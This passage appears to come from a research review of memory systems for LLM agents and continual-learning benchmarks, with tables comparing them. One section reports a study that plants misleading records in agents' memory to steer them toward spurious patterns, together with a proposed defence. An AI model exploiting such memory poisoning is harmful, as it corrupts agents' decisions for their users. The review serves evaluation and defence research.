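| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
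| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

Memory improved accuracy on the original tasks but also made agents far more likely to follow the planted patterns. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because an agent without memory can't read the planted records. A more informative control would give the same agent equally long records in which fridge-first attempts failed as often as they succeeded.

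*The Trap of Trajectory* tracks how accurate an agent's decisions were after it retrieved a misleading record. Accuracy fell, but how it fell over time depended on the memory system and the task, and it sometimes partly recovered. The paper gives no single figure for how much the planted patterns reduced task success.

The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how the system stores and ranks notes. Each note has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CAMEL subtracts from it the average embedding of the notes written in the same step, to remove what they share because of their setting. It also decides whether to store a note by how much it differs from existing ones, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. At retrieval, it ranks notes lower if their relevance seems to depend on the setting. It needs no extra calls to the language model.

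CAMEL raised the accuracy of G-Memory, using Llama 4 on ALFWorld, from 83.4 to 91.0 per cent on the original tasks and reduced the ratio for explicit confounding from 41.9 to 22.9. But the published improvements are implausibly uniform. Tests of G-Memory and AriGraph on four datasets with three types of pattern gave 24 reductions, of which 22 are exactly 19.0 points for explicit confounding, 19.3 for unmeasured confounding or 18.4 for collider bias. Other results in the same paper often vary by several points between runs, so separate measurements should not agree this closely. Until someone reproduces the results, they are a poor guide to how well CAMEL works.

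### Whether agents use the content of their notes

An agent may do better with a memory for reasons unrelated to what the notes contain. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests for this by copying each task at the point where the agent's working context was first replaced and the agent had to continue from its saved files. One copy kept its notes, one had blank notes, and one received notes of similar length from another task in the same environment. Blank notes reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and the other task's notes reduced it by 11.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from content specific to the task. The remaining 2.6 points may reflect general knowledge of the environment.

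Swapping an agent's stored notes to see whether it uses them can mislead unless the test also measures how much outcomes vary from background noise. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) studies robots that have to remember a colour. Replacing a stored record with one containing a different fact changed 14.2 per cent of outcomes, but replacing it with one containing the same fact changed 13.1 per cent, and altering the stored numbers by the smallest possible amount changed 11.9 per cent. The first figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the robots used the fact.

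*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) proposes a comparison for individual notes. A model attempts a task with and without note m, alongside identical filler text F:

$$\Delta U(m,t)=U(t\mid m,F)-U(t\mid F)$$

U is the model's score on task t. The protocol then subtracts the average effect on matched control tasks from the average effect on tasks whose answer the note contains. Like the random masks used with pictures, the control tasks show how much any note of that kind changes the result.

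### Benchmarks for learning across tasks

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing an agent that keeps its memory with a matched agent whose memory is reset. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) build this comparison into the main score of *Continual Learning Bench*. They run each system once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem, and call the difference in reward the gain.

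In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more if it needs fewer exploratory queries. It can learn, for example, that some tables give prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes and some of this knowledge becomes outdated.

The best system kept the whole conversation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context and achieved 25.4 per cent of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this approach outperforms dedicated memory systems. But with GPT-5.4, it tied with Mem0 at about 20 per cent.

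The gain measures how much past experience helped, but not which part of that experience helped. Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions. It was close to zero for two configurations, so almost all their benefit came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. These configurations may have learned local cues that stopped working when conditions changed, or failed to reuse lessons that still applied. In the epidemiology tasks, spurious correlations seemed to mislead agents, but the benchmark does not isolate these correlations.

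In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured whether an example of one task helped or harmed a language model on another. They then controlled which tasks an agent met by building sequences of mostly helpful or mostly harmful ones, and tested the agent on the same task at intervals. Order mattered even when tasks were not selected this way. In a preliminary study of four agents, one fell from first to last in average performance when the same 50 tasks came in a different order.

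Their scores again use familiar names in new ways. FWT compares later attempts at the test task with the first attempt. BWT counts only rises above the score after a short warm-up of helpful tasks, and forgetting counts only falls below it. If G is the gain from the warm-up, then

$$\text{FWT}=G+\text{BWT}-\text{forgetting}$$

On coding tasks, the agent HippoRAG-v2 showed 5.3 points of forgetting after mostly helpful histories and 16.2 after mostly harmful ones. But the formula gives a warm-up gain of −0.4 points in the first case and +17.2 in the second. Much of the extra forgetting may therefore reflect the larger gain the agent could lose in the second case. Comparing the two histories on the same test tasks would be fairer. *PATH-Bench* does this in a shorter experiment and finds that the most recent tasks have the greatest influence.

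*VibeMemBench* (2026) has the most complete set of controls. It contains 111 programming tasks, each paired with a lesson from earlier work that had helped a reference model. When five other models received the same lessons, their success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 points, and none of the increases was clearly different from zero. Irrelevant everyday sentences slightly lowered the scores of the three models that received them, so extra text alone does not explain the gains. When four existing memory systems had to find useful lessons themselves, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and memory system did not beat the same model without memory.

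*Continual Learning Exam* uses 120 sequences of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. With feedback and a second attempt, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code agent passed 47.7 per cent of all the assignments. It passed the second assignment in 66 per cent of the sequences that reached it, the third in 69 per cent, the fourth in 85 per cent and the fifth in 70 per cent. These rates can't show whether the agent learned, because the sequences that remain at each stage are probably the easier ones. According to the paper, measuring the contribution of retained knowledge would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset.

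*LifeMem* (2026) reports overall performance and BWT for several memory methods, and its performance comparison includes ReAct, a standard agent design without long-term memory.

None of the four benchmarks in the table below removes a suspected coincidence from an agent's own notes and then repeats the later tasks. *The Trap of Trajectory* comes closer, but it plants the misleading patterns, so it can't show how often agents record such coincidences on their own.

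| Benchmark | Main scores | No-memory or reset baseline | Shuffled or irrelevant memory | Cue-removed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Bench* | Reward and gain | Yes | No | No, but conditions change during some tasks |
| *PATH-Bench* | Average performance, FWT, BWT, forgetting | For average performance only | No, but it varies how helpful the history is | No |
| *VibeMemBench* | Tasks solved, steps, tokens | Yes | Irrelevant text, for three of five models | No |
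| *Continual Learning Exam* | Assignments passed, overall and by level | No | No | No |
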